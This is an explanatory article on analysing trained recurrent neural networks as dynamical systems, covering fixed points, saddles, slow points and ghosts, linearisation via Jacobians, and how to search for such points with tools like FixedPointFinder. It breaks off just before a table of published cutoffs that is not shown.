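# Reverse-engineering recurrent neural networks by linearising them around fixed and slow points

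## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

In a recurrent neural network, some of what the units compute at one moment returns to them as input at the next. This feedback gives the network a memory, so it suits data that arrive in order, such as the words of a sentence. Neuroscientists also train recurrent networks as models of brain circuits.

Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The result is a large table of connection strengths, usually with no explanation of how the network produces its outputs. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, contrast this with older models that designers built around a known mechanism and could therefore explain.

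Sussillo and Barak treat the trained network as a dynamical system, meaning a system whose current state determines how it changes next. They look for states where the network stays still (fixed points) or almost still (slow points), approximate its behaviour near each one with a simpler linear system, and try to work out the whole computation from these approximations.

### State and update

The state of a network is the full set of numbers it carries from one step to the next. In a simple network, these are the activities of all the units. In an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a common design with a separate memory store), they are the hidden values and the cell values. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define the state more generally as whatever is enough, along with the present input, to determine the future without knowing the past. If the state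 consists of N numbers, it is a point in N-dimensional space, and the path this point traces as the network runs is its trajectory.

The rule that moves the point is the update. In discrete time it takes the current state h and input x and returns the next state:

$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)).$$

In continuous time the rule returns a velocity instead:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = F(h(t), x(t)).$$

A fixed point is a state that does not change under a constant input. In discrete time, F gives the next state, so a fixed point satisfies F(h, x) = h. In continuous time, F gives the state's rate of change, so a fixed point satisfies F(h, x) = 0. In both cases, the fixed points generally change if the constant input changes.

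The continuous-time networks that Sussillo and Barak analysed have the form

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -h_i + \sum_k W_{ik}\tanh(h_k) + \sum_k B_{ik}x_k.$$

The first term makes each unit's activity decay if nothing sustains it. The second is feedback from the other units through the connection matrix W, and the third is the input. The difficulty comes from tanh, which is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens towards −1 and 1. The same small disturbance therefore has a large effect in one part of the state space and hardly any in another.

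### A plane with three fixed points

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the vocabulary with a system of only two variables:

$$\frac{dh_1}{dt} = (1-h_1^2)\,h_2, \qquad \frac{dh_2}{dt} = \frac{h_1}{2} - h_2.$$

We can draw the dynamics as a small arrow at every point on a sheet of paper, showing which way the state moves from there and how fast. The arrows shrink to zero length at three points: (1, 1/2), (−1, −1/2) and the origin. The first two are attractors, because all the arrows near each one lead into it and a state that starts nearby ends up there.

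The origin is a saddle. Arrows point towards it along one line and away from it along another. Two states that start close together on opposite sides of the incoming line both drift towards the origin, slow down, and then move apart, each to a different attractor.

A repeller is a fixed point that nearby states leave in every direction. This system has none, but reversing all the arrows would turn both attractors into repellers. The saddle would still be a saddle, but states would leave along the line they used to approach on, and approach along the line they used to leave on.

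*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a technical report from the University of California, San Diego, illustrates the same ideas with a ball on a landscape, where valleys are attractors and hilltops are repellers. The report points out that the analogy is flawed because a real ball gathers speed and can roll through a small valley, whereas a network always moves in small steps near a fixed point, even one that repels.

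### Derivatives, eigenvalues and eigenvectors

Whether a fixed point attracts or repels depends on what happens to a small displacement from it. One unit is enough to see this. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, considered a single unit that feeds back on itself, with the update

$$h(t+1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10h(t)-5)}}.$$

The unit has fixed points at 0.5 and at roughly 0.007 and 0.993. Starting from 0.6, it goes to 0.73, 0.91 and 0.98 in three steps; starting from 0.4, it falls towards 0.007 in the same way. The slope of the update curve at the fixed points explains both runs. At 0.5 the slope is 2.5, so each step multiplies a small displacement by about 2.5. At the two outer points the slope is about 0.07, so each step shrinks a small displacement to about 7% of its size.

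With N units there are N × N slopes, one for the effect of each unit on each other unit. The matrix that holds them is the Jacobian. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, distinguish the recurrent Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the update with respect to the state, from the input Jacobian, which contains the derivatives with respect to the input. Write Δh for a small displacement of the state from a fixed point, and Δx for a small departure of the input from its constant value. Then in discrete time

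$$\Delta h(t+1) \approx J^{\mathrm{rec}}\,\Delta h(t) + J^{\mathrm{inp}}\,\Delta x(t).$$

A matrix usually turns a displacement as well as stretching it, but along certain directions it only stretches or shrinks it. These directions are the matrix's eigenvectors, and the scaling factor for each is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors let us split a network of N interacting units into N independent patterns, called modes, each about as easy to analyse as the single unit above.

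In discrete time, a mode decays if its eigenvalue has magnitude less than 1 and grows if the magnitude is greater than 1. A negative eigenvalue makes the displacement jump to the opposite side at every step, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes it rotate. In continuous time, eigenvalues are rates of change, so a mode grows if the real part of its eigenvalue is positive and decays if it is negative.

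For the two-variable system, the Jacobian at the origin is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1/2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 0.37 and −1.37. The first goes with the direction (1, 0.37), the line along which states leave, and the second with (1, −1.37), the line along which they arrive. At each attractor both eigenvalues are −1, and every small displacement decays.

### The hypothesis of 2013

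Sussillo and Barak proposed that we can understand how a network computes by finding the fixed points near its usual trajectories, both stable and unstable, and studying the linear dynamics around them. They extended this claim to slow points, states at which the network's activity changes so slowly that they are effectively fixed for the duration of the task.

Unstable fixed points, especially saddles, are harder to find than attractors. An analyst can usually find attractors by running the network forward until it settles, although some networks cycle or wander chaotically instead. Running the equations backward in time finds repellers, but neither method works for saddles. In the two-variable system, a forward run reaches the origin only if it starts exactly on the incoming line. An error of one part in a million along the outgoing direction grows to full size in about 38 units of time.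 Running backward has the same problem, because the incoming line becomes the outgoing one. The problem gets worse in larger networks. In a thousand-unit network, a saddle with a single unstable direction has 999 directions that repel when time runs in reverse.

A saddle with one unstable mode can gather states from a large region through its many stable modes and send them on to one of two attractors. A network could plausibly make a choice this way, and an analyst who knew only the attractors would see the options but not what decides between them. Sussillo and Barak therefore searched for fixed points by minimising a measure of the network's speed, which is zero at every fixed point, stable or not.

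The hypothesis is empirical, since a trained network does not mathematically have to operate near fixed or slow points. Sussillo and Barak supported it with three trained networks (a three-bit memory, a sine-wave generator and a running average of two inputs), but acknowledged that the tasks were deliberately simple and that harder ones might give different results.

### Earlier work

The idea of explaining a trained network by its dynamics was more than twenty years old by then. Zipser (1991), in *Recurrent Network Model of the Neural Mechanism of Short-Term Active Memory*, trained a recurrent network on a short-term memory task and found that its units behaved over time like memory-related neurons recorded in monkeys. McAuley and Stampfli (1994), in *Analysis of the Effects of Noise on a Model*, explain that the network had to hold a cued value between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time,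 and that it did this by relaxing slowly towards an attractor. The value was lost once the network reached the attractor. In John Hopfield's better-known 1982 memory model, by contrast, the attractors are themselves the memories.

Zipser had also noticed that random noise in the units could make the memory last longer. McAuley and Stampfli explained this with a single unit of the same kind as Wiles and Elman's, but with a gain of 6 instead of 10. The unit's update curve bends downward above the midpoint, so noisy steps there give a slightly lower value on average than a noiseless step. A remembered value of 0.6 drifts up towards the higher attractor, and the noise slows this drift. The single unit closely reproduced the larger network's responses, which is decent evidence for the explanation, but McAuley and Stampfli only expected it to carry over to the larger network and did not analyse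 that network.

In *Phase-Space Learning* (1995), Tsung and Cottrell trained networks directly on samples of where the state should move from each point. One network that learned four separate cycles also acquired five unstable fixed points. At least four of these are unsurprising, since every cycle in a two-dimensional flow must enclose a fixed point.

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked what dynamics a network must have to imitate a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. According to the textbook restatement *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a network that does this robustly must divide its state space into separate closed regions. A corollary stated that networks with noise in their state can perform only finite-state computations. Its proof had a technical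 flaw, and Casey published a correction.

The closest precursor to the 2013 method is Wiles and Elman's work on a network that learned to count. The network read n a's followed by n b's, predicting the next symbol at each step, and had to predict the start of a new string after the last b. No finite-state machine can do this for every n. Wiles and Elman trained 20 networks with two hidden units each on strings up to n = 11. In the network that generalised best, both units oscillated, whereas they had expected to find a unit whose activity rose with every a.

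*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* explains the oscillation by linearising around fixed points, with separate dynamics for each input. In the report's successful network, a constant input of a gives an attractor with a leading eigenvalue of −0.71. Each a moves the state closer to the attractor, on alternating sides, so the remaining distance records how many a's the network has read. A constant input of b gives a saddle with an eigenvalue of −1.455, and each b moves the state further away. If the two rates cancel, the state crosses the line for "new string" after the right number of b's. The report compares four networks; the products in the last column are calculated from its figures.

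| Network | Longest n learned | Eigenvalue during a | Eigenvalue during b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 16 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

A product of 1 would mean that each b exactly undoes one a. The product is close to 1 in the two networks that generalised beyond their training and far from 1 in the other two. Four networks are a small sample, and matched rates are not enough, because the switch from a to b must also put the state at the right distance from the saddle. The mechanism is also delicate, since after 16 a's the second network's count depends on a distance about 0.4 per cent of the original, which fits with Casey's point about noise.

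Rodriguez and Wiles, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting* (1997), found the same near-reciprocal eigenvalues in a five-unit network trained on a simple palindrome language, although no network in that study learned its whole training set. Later authors usually cite the journal paper on the original task, *A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman, 1999). By the time Tiňo, Horne and Giles (2001) reviewed the subject, researchers already regarded saddles as possible ingredients of working memory and stack-like behaviour.

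Researchers already knew that saddles matter before Sussillo and Barak's 2013 paper. In a network with two hidden units, an analyst can draw arrows showing how the state changes and see roughly where the fixed points are. This is impossible with a thousand units, but the search that Sussillo and Barak introduced still works at that size. They also made the argument for including slow points.

### The order of work

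An analysis of this kind goes through six steps.

1. Hold the input constant at a value that matters for the task. For a network that receives brief pulses this is often zero, the input between pulses. The counting network needed two separate analyses, one for a and one for b.
2. Search for fixed and slow points, starting from states that the network visits while doing its task.
3. Compute the Jacobians at each point. For the continuous-time network above, the recurrent Jacobian has entries −δᵢⱼ + Wᵢⱼ tanh′(hⱼ), where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.
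4. Read off the eigenvalues and eigenvectors to see which displacements persist, which die out, and where the unstable ones lead.
5. Assemble a mechanism by working out how trajectories pass from the neighbourhood of one point to the next, and what the inputs do to them on the way.
6. Test the mechanism on the full nonlinear network. If a saddle supposedly separates two memories, for instance, gradually stronger input pulses should bring the state closer and closer to the saddle and then tip it over to the other side.

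## Where a linear approximation can be trusted

We can compute a Jacobian at any state, but at some states the resulting linear system behaves nothing like the network. So before drawing conclusions from a Jacobian, we need to know which states are worth linearising around and how far from each one the approximation holds.

### Two inequalities

Hold the input constant and write the continuous-time update as dh/dt = F(h). Pick a candidate state h\* and a displacement Δh from it. A Taylor expansion splits the velocity at the displaced state into terms of increasing order:

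$$F(h^*+\Delta h) = F(h^*) + J\,\Delta h + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta h\,F''(h^*)\,\Delta h + \dots$$

The constant term is the velocity at h\*. The linear term contains J, the recurrent Jacobian at h\*. The quadratic term contains the second derivatives of F and grows with the square of the displacement.

Sussillo and Barak look for states and displacements where the linear term is larger than both the constant and the quadratic term:

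$$|J\,\Delta h| > |F(h^*)|, \qquad |J\,\Delta h| > \left|\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta h\,F''(h^*)\,\Delta h\right|.$$

The first inequality sets a minimum distance from h\* and the second a maximum. This is easiest to see with one variable. If the velocity at displacement δ is c + λδ + bδ², the two inequalities become

$$\frac{|c|}{|\lambda|} < |\delta| < \frac{|\lambda|}{|b|}.$$

At a fixed point c = 0, so every small enough displacement qualifies, provided λ is not zero. At a slow point c is small but not zero, so the smallest displacements no longer qualify, and Sussillo and Barak describe the region around the point as "annulus-like". A small λ narrows this region by moving its inner edge outward and its outer edge inward. If λ² is smaller than |cb|, no region is left.

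In discrete time, F gives the next state, so the same argument applies to the change per step, F(h) − h, and to the matrix J − I, where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvalue of 0 in continuous time therefore corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1 in discrete time.

A change in the input can add a further error, depending on the network. In the continuous-time network of the previous section, the input enters outside the tanh, so the velocity is exactly linear in the input, and a strong pulse makes the approximation inaccurate only by pushing the state far from h\*. In networks that pass the input through the nonlinearity, the input must also stay close to its constant value for the approximation to be accurate.

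### The three fixed points again

For the two-variable system of the previous section, dh₁/dt = (1 − h₁²)h₂ and dh₂/dt = h₁/2 − h₂, the Jacobian at any state is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -2h_1h_2 & 1-h_1^2 \\ 1/2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the origin this is the saddle's matrix from before, with one growing and one decaying mode. At both attractors, (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2), the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1/2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

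with the eigenvalue −1 twice. It has only one eigenvector, (0, 1), so here the system does not split into two independent modes. A displacement d in h₁ decays as d·e^(−t), but on the way it feeds into h₂, which first moves by up to 0.18d and then decays too.

The second inequality greatly overestimates how far from the attractor at (1, 1/2) the linear approximation can be trusted. If h₁ is displaced by u and h₂ is unchanged, the exact velocity is (−u − u²/2, u/2). The linear part has length 1.12|u| and the quadratic part 0.5u², so the inequality holds up to |u| = 2.24. But at u = −2 the state is (−1, 1/2), and under the linear approximation it returns to (1, 1/2). In the actual system, h₁ stays at −1 and the state goes to the other attractor.

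For a linear approximation to be trusted, the linear term should be much larger than the quadratic one. Sussillo and Barak measured the ratio in their sine-wave generator, whose trajectories run far from its fixed points. The linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term on all 51 trajectories. The neglected quadratic term could therefore be up to half as large as the linear one, so I think the check supports only a rough description of the dynamics.

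At the origin, the quadratic term is zero, so the second inequality holds at every distance and cannot show where the approximation fails. The first neglected term is the cubic one, −h₁²h₂, so the approximation replaces (1 − h₁²)h₂ with h₂. The true value is 4 per cent lower than this at h₁ = 0.2 and 25 per cent lower at 0.5, and at h₁ = 1 the true velocity of h₁ is zero. The tanh network has the same problem at h = 0, where the second derivative of tanh vanishes. A safer check in both cases is to compare J Δh with the full F(h\* + Δh) at states the network visits.

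### Hyperbolic fixed points

The Hartman–Grobman theorem applies near hyperbolic fixed points, meaning those whose Jacobian has no eigenvalue with a real part of zero in continuous time, or a magnitude of 1 in discrete time. Near such a point, a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse turns the trajectories of the nonlinear system into those of its linearisation. (In discrete time, the update must also be invertible near the point.) So if the linearisation has one unstable direction, the network does too. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) cites the theorem as the theoretical support for the whole fixed-point method.

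The theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood, and a change of coordinates that is merely continuous need not preserve rates. For example, if dy/dt = −y with y positive, then z = y¹⁰ satisfies dz/dt = −10z, so a slow mode and one ten times faster count as equivalent. Stronger versions for smooth updates preserve the rates at the point itself, but an analyst who wants to use a time constant some distance away still has to rely on the inequalities.

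The theorem also does not cover marginal eigenvalues. Consider four systems with one variable each:

| Velocity dh/dt | What happens near h = 0 |
|---|---|
| −h³ | states return to 0 |
| h³ | states leave 0 |
| h² | states below 0 approach it, states above 0 leave |
| 0 | every state stays where it is |

All four systems have a fixed point at 0 with slope zero, so they have the same linearisation, in which nothing moves. This is awkward for anyone studying memory, because a network needs a mode that neither grows nor decays to hold a number indefinitely, and only the last system actually holds one. In the first system, the value decays slowly. A value of 0.1 takes 150 units of time to halve, and the next halving takes 600.

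Arbitrarily small changes to the equations can also alter the arrangement of trajectories around non-hyperbolic points, as Koch and Nandan (2026) note in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*. For example, adding a small negative constant to h² gives two fixed points, and adding a small positive one gives none.

Computed eigenvalues are almost never exactly marginal, so the theorem nearly always applies, but the region where the linear approximation holds can be very small. For example, the system dh/dt = −0.001h + h² has a hyperbolic attractor at 0 with a time constant of 1,000. It also has a second fixed point at h = 0.001, and states above that diverge, so the linear approximation holds only in a region smaller than 0.001.

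Trained networks can have fixed points that are nearly non-hyperbolic. Smith and colleagues trained networks jointly with linear approximations of them on a three-bit memory task. The memory states were eight fixed points that typically had two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, which means growth or decay over about 40 steps or more. They call non-hyperbolic points a potential theoretical issue but add that these have not caused major trouble in practice. When they linearised networks trained without the joint approximation and ran them forward for many steps, errors accumulated until the trajectory diverged, so they compared only one-step-ahead predictions for those networks.

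Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global linearization without hyperbolicity*, prove an extension that covers some marginal cases. If a fixed point is asymptotically stable, meaning that nearby states stay near and eventually converge to it, then linearising coordinates exist even when it is not hyperbolic. For dh/dt = −h³ and positive h, the coordinate y = e^(−1/(2h²)) gives dy/dt = −y. However, we can choose any decay rates for the linear system, so they don't show how fast the network forgets. The extension also does not cover a line of fixed points, because a state displaced along the line does not come back.

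### Slow points

At a slow point hₛ the constant term remains in the approximation:

$$\frac{d\,\Delta h}{dt} \approx J\,\Delta h + F(h_s).$$

A system of this form, linear plus a constant, is called affine. Sussillo and Barak treat the constant as a steady input and report that it was negligible in practice. Whether it is negligible depends on how long the task lasts. Since q = ½|F|², the state moves at a speed of 0.0014 when q = 10⁻⁶, or about 0.04 in 30 units of time. When q = 10⁻⁴, it moves about 0.42 in the same time, which could easily matter.

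If J is invertible, the affine system has a fixed point at Δh = −J⁻¹F(hₛ). When this displacement is tiny and the quadratic term there is negligible, the slow point is close to a real fixed point, and an analyst can treat it as one. When J has an eigenvalue near zero, the displacement can be too large for the linear approximation to hold, and the analyst needs to consider the drift separately.

### Passing a ghost

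Sussillo and Barak's second two-variable example shows what this drift looks like:

$$\frac{dh_1}{dt} = h_2 - h_1^2 - \tfrac14 - a, \qquad \frac{dh_2}{dt} = h_1 - h_2.$$

For negative a there are two fixed points, an attractor and a saddle, at h₁ = h₂ = ½ ± √(−a). They merge at a = 0, an event known as a saddle-node bifurcation, and for positive a there is no fixed point. What remains is a ghost, a local minimum of speed at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2). The velocity there is −a/2 in each coordinate, and the Jacobian is

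$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, with eigenvector (1, 1), and −2, with eigenvector (1, −1). Sussillo and Barak give the second eigenvalue as −√2 in both the author manuscript and the journal version, but this must be a slip, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here is −2.

States therefore converge quickly on a path along the diagonal and then drift along it. To find out how long the drift takes, write s = h₁ − 1/2 and add the two equations, which gives a total velocity of −(a + s²). On the slow path both coordinates move at nearly the same speed, so each takes about half:

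$$\frac{ds}{dt} \approx -\frac{a+s^2}{2}, \qquad \text{passage time} \approx \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{2\,ds}{a+s^2} = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt a}.$$

At a = 0.01 the passage takes about 63 units of time, half of it within 0.1 of the ghost. At a = 0.3, the value in Sussillo and Barak's illustration, it takes 11.5 units.

The affine approximation at the ghost drops the s² term and gives a constant drift of −a/2. At a = 0.01, the state would take 200 time units to go from s = 0.5 to s = −0.5 at this drift, but it actually takes about 55.

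Both inequalities fail for any displacement along (1, 1), because J Δh is zero there and the linear term is smaller than the constant and quadratic terms at every distance. For a sideways displacement r(1, −1), the linear term exceeds the constant term once |r| is greater than a/4, or 0.0025 at a = 0.01, and exceeds the quadratic term up to |r| = 2.8. The annulus therefore has a gap along the path the state follows. Linearising at the ghost describes well how trajectories converge on the path, but describes poorly how long they stay there.

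### Why every ghost has a zero eigenvalue

The zero eigenvalue in this example is no coincidence. The gradient of q is

$$\nabla q = J^{\top}F.$$

At a local minimum the gradient is zero. Either F = 0, and the state is a fixed point, or the transpose of J maps the nonzero velocity F to zero. In the second case J is singular, so it has an eigenvalue of 0. In discrete time, the same argument gives an eigenvalue of 1. This holds for any smooth network, whatever its task or size.

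In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) point out that the velocity is a left eigenvector of the Jacobian (an eigenvector of its transpose). Sussillo and Barak call it only a zero eigenvector. The distinction doesn't matter in their example, where the matrix is symmetric, but in general it does. For example, in the system dh₁/dt = c + h₁² and dh₂/dt = 2h₁ − h₂, with c small and positive, speed is lowest at the origin, where the velocity points along the h₁ axis. The right eigenvector for eigenvalue 0 is (1, 2), and the slow path runs in that direction, 63 degrees away from the velocity. An analyst who wants to find where the state drifts therefore needs the right eigenvector.

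An eigenvalue of 0 means an infinite time constant, which an analyst could easily mistake for a sign that the network stores a number. Every ghost has an eigenvalue of 0, so the eigenvalue alone is not evidence of memory. When all the other modes at a ghost decay, Dinc and colleagues reduce the motion past it to dκ/dt = r + κ², where κ is a rescaled position along the slow path. The equation has no linear term because the velocity at the ghost is a left eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. A state that starts at the centre escapes after π/(2√r), so a ghost can work as a delayed switch, and cutting r to a quarter doubles the delay. They trained a 100-unit network, with connections that reduced its dynamics to one variable, to turn its output on after 100 milliseconds, and it developed a ghost that it used to keep time.

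One way to tell a ghost from a store is to compare the Jacobians on either side of it. Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2023), in *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems*, computed eigenvalues throughout the slow region of a two-variable ghost. The largest eigenvalue passed from negative to positive along the direction of travel, whereas around a saddle it stayed positive. In Sussillo and Barak's example, the eigenvalue also rises, from about −0.095 at s = 0.1 to zero at the ghost and 0.105 at s = −0.1. Along a line attractor, by contrast, it stays close to zero.

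Koch and Nandan use a stricter definition of a ghost, which also requires a saddle-node bifurcation at nearby parameter values, because nonzero minima of q also occur in slow passages with other causes. Under either definition, J has a zero eigenvalue because the point is a minimum of q. But if a search stops as soon as q falls below some cutoff, the gradient there may be far from zero. The ratio |∇q|/|F| is an upper limit on the smallest factor by which J can stretch a vector, so J must be nearly singular when the ratio is tiny. If the ratio is large, a near-zero eigenvalue needs another explanation, and memory is a reasonable candidate.

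## Finding the fixed and slow points

Since the fixed points change with the input, an analyst has to choose which input to hold constant before searching. A network with a single unit shows how much this choice can matter:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + 2\tanh(h) + I.$$

With I = 0 the unit has attractors at −1.92 and 1.92 and an unstable fixed point at 0, so it can store one bit. With I = 1 it has only one fixed point, an attractor at 2.99. An analyst who searched only with I = 1 would conclude that the unit has no memory. One who searched only with I = 0 would find both memories but not how a pulse switches between them. (A pulse of height 1 has to last about 3.1 units of time to carry the state from −1.92 past 0.)

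### Choosing the input

Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero when they searched for fixed points in their three-bit memory and running-average networks. Both networks receive brief pulses, and they wanted to learn where the state settles after a pulse. This search finds the stored memories and the saddles between them, but not how the state moves during a pulse.

The sine-wave generator needed a different choice of input for the search, because a constant input sets which of 51 frequencies it produces. Sussillo and Barak included the matching input in each search and found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. None of these points exists without the input. Each input defines a separate system, so the 51 searches don't show what happens while the input is changing from one value to another.

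Text is harder because the network gets a new word at every step. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell positive reviews from negative ones and searched for fixed points with the input set to zero. They also tried linearising around the mean word embedding (the average of the network's word vectors) and got the same results, which is unsurprising because the mean was within 0.008 of zero. Neither input represents an actual word, so the fixed points show what the network would do if the text stopped, and the analyst has to add the effect of real words through the input Jacobian. Even then, words like "not" cause problems because they push the state away from the fixed points for several steps and change how the network responds to the words that follow.

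If a task has distinct phases, each phase needs its own search. Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025), in *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, trained 128-unit networks to respond when two successive cues differed in length. They searched separately with the cue on and with it off. In networks that had first practised on a simpler version of the task, the state approached a fixed point while the cue was on and settled into a repeating cycle when it was off. With only one search, they would have missed half of the mechanism. A cue lasts only 2 or 5 seconds, so the state may never reach the cue-on fixed point, but that point still shows where the state is heading.

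For tasks with a context signal, the input held constant during the search should include that signal. Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025), in *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, studied the delays in five working-memory tasks. During these delays, the network receives a constant signal to keep fixating and another that identifies the task. A search with all inputs set to zero would find the fixed and slow points of a network that is not doing any of the five tasks.

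Analysts usually turn off random noise as well, as Bowler and colleagues did, although it can matter a great deal. In their networks without the practice phase, input noise often pushed the state towards the cue-on fixed point too soon, so the network responded early. Analysts can use the noise-free fixed points to see where such a push leads, but not to tell how often it happens.

### The search

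The speed function in continuous time is

$$q(h) = \tfrac12|F(h)|^2,$$

and in discrete time it is half the squared length of F(h, x) − h. Since q is zero only at fixed points, an ordinary optimiser can look for them by making q small. In an LSTM, the hidden values can stay almost still while the cell values are changing, so a search over the hidden values alone could report fixed points that don't exist.

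The search goes as follows:

1. Run the trained network on typical trials and take a random sample of the states it visits.
2. If wanted, add a little noise to these states, so that some searches start slightly off the usual trajectories.
3. From each one, adjust h to reduce q, leaving the connections and the input unchanged.
4. Stop when q falls below a cutoff or stops improving.
5. Merge results that are nearly identical.
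6. Discard points far outside the region that the network visits.

The starting states should include states from when the network switches between conditions, because the saddles are probably near there. For the three-bit memory, Sussillo and Barak ran the network through all the transitions between memories, sampled 600 states, and found 26 distinct fixed points from them. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started from 10,000 states in their sentiment networks.

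In the two-variable system from the first section, q has a minimum at the saddle as well as at both attractors. The lowest point on the ridge between the saddle at (0, 0) and the attractor at (1, 1/2) is at about (0.64, 0.23), so a search can start quite far from the saddle and still end there.

### How the optimiser reduces q

The simplest optimisers follow the gradient of q, which is JᵀF, downhill. Faster ones also use the curvature of q, given by its matrix of second derivatives:

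$$\nabla^2 q = J^{\top}J + \sum_k F_k\,\nabla^2F_k.$$

Sussillo and Barak kept only the first term, which is known as the Gauss–Newton approximation and needs no second derivatives of the network. The approximation gets better as the search approaches a fixed point, because F goes to zero there and takes the second term with it. If J is invertible, a full Gauss–Newton step changes the state by

$$-(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}F = -J^{-1}F.$$

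In the two-variable system, the velocity at (0.3, 0.1) is (0.091, 0.05) and q is 0.0054. A search starting there moves first to (−0.046, −0.023), where q is 0.00026. The next two steps reduce q to 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ and then to 2.4 × 10⁻²³, by which point the search is practically at the saddle. If we ran the system itself from (0.3, 0.1), it would go to the attractor at (1, 1/2).

The Gauss–Newton approximation works badly at ghosts. J has a zero eigenvalue there, so JᵀJ has zero curvature along one direction, and all the curvature of q in that direction comes from the term that the approximation drops. In the previous section's ghost example with a = 0.01, the true curvature of q is about 0.005 along the slow path and 4 across it. Optimisers that limit the length of each step can still reach the ghost, but they may need many iterations.

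Simple gradient descent is also slow in such narrow valleys. If the modes are orthogonal, a mode with rate λ gives q a curvature of λ². Modes at rates 1 and 0.01 then give curvatures that differ by a factor of 10,000, so gradient descent needs on the order of 10,000 steps to settle along the slower mode. Bowler and colleagues used Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size separately for each coordinate. This adaptation helps most when the slow direction involves only a few units, and less when it is spread across all of them.

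Gradient methods never have to form the whole Jacobian, because software can compute JᵀF directly. For very large states, the later eigenvalue analysis also has to avoid the full matrix, for instance by power iteration.

### When to stop, merge and discard

Sussillo and Barak used two stopping rules. To find fixed points and ghosts, they let the optimiser run until it finished. They called the result a fixed point if the final q was about as small as the optimiser's tolerance, and a ghost if it was larger. To find slow points, they stopped the optimiser as soon as q fell below a chosen cutoff.

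These rules gave very different results for the running-average network, which stores two numbers as a position on a plane of slow points. When Sussillo and Barak looked for the best minima they could find, they got two points with q around 10⁻²¹. An analyst who saw only these two might think the network had two memories. When the researchers instead stopped once q fell just below 10⁻¹⁰, they collected 2,000 points across the plane. They chose this cutoff as a compromise, because a stricter one improves the linear approximations but covers less of the plane.

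They also admitted that the two best points might be ghosts rather than true fixed points. At q = 10⁻²¹ the state would move only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ in 1,000 units of time, so the distinction doesn't matter in practice.

The merging distance, within which two search results count as one point, should depend on the slowest mode. If a candidate has speed √(2q) along a mode of rate λ, the true fixed point is about √(2q)/|λ| away. With q = 10⁻¹² and λ = 0.001, this is 0.0014, so two searches for the same fixed point could easily end that far apart. An analyst using a merging distance of 0.0001 would then count that point twice.

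When slow points form a line or plane, no distance for merging nearby search results is correct. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve in each type of network. The curve is the useful finding, because the number of points depends on how many searches they ran and which results they merged.

A fixed point far from every state the network visits may solve the equations but play no role in the task. But the fixed points of the sine-wave generator also lay some distance from the trajectories, in the middle of the loops, and they explained the oscillations. An analyst should therefore compare a point's distance with the overall spread of the visited states, because a rule based only on the distance to the nearest visited state could discard the most useful points.

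### FixedPointFinder and similar software

*FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is a toolbox that automates this work. The user supplies a trained network, a set of starting states and an input, and the toolbox returns the fixed points with their Jacobians. It was first written for TensorFlow, and its documentation, as copied by ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, now also covers PyTorch. The index's April 2026 page for the toolbox lists seven open issues and dates the last change to July 2024. The toolbox is still available, but anyone using it with newer versions of TensorFlow or PyTorch should first try it on a network whose fixed points they already know.

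Other finders work with JAX, another library that computes derivatives automatically. Bowler and colleagues modified a search program from Google Research, and the package canns includes a finder for networks built with BrainPy. By default, the canns finder uses tolerances of 10⁻¹² for q and 10⁻²⁰ for the change in q, and runs for at most 5,000 iterations.

A tolerance of 10⁻¹² is close to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, which deep-learning software commonly uses. Rounding a number slightly above 1 to 32 bits can change it by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. Across a thousand units, this can add up to an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the velocity, which would give a q of about 2 × 10⁻¹² even at a perfect fixed point. An analyst who wants a smaller q should switch to 64-bit numbers for the search.

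### Cutoffs and drift

Published cutoffs for q differ by many orders of magnitude, and the definitions of q differ as well. Sussillo and Barak take half the squared speed, whereas Maheswaranathan and colleagues leave out the half and divide by the number of units. To compare them, we can convert each cutoff into a speed and multiply by the length of the task. With the usual definition,

$$\text{speed} = \sqrt{2q}, \qquad \text{drift} \approx T\sqrt{2q},$$

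where T is how long the network has to hold the state. The last two columns of the table are calculated in this way.

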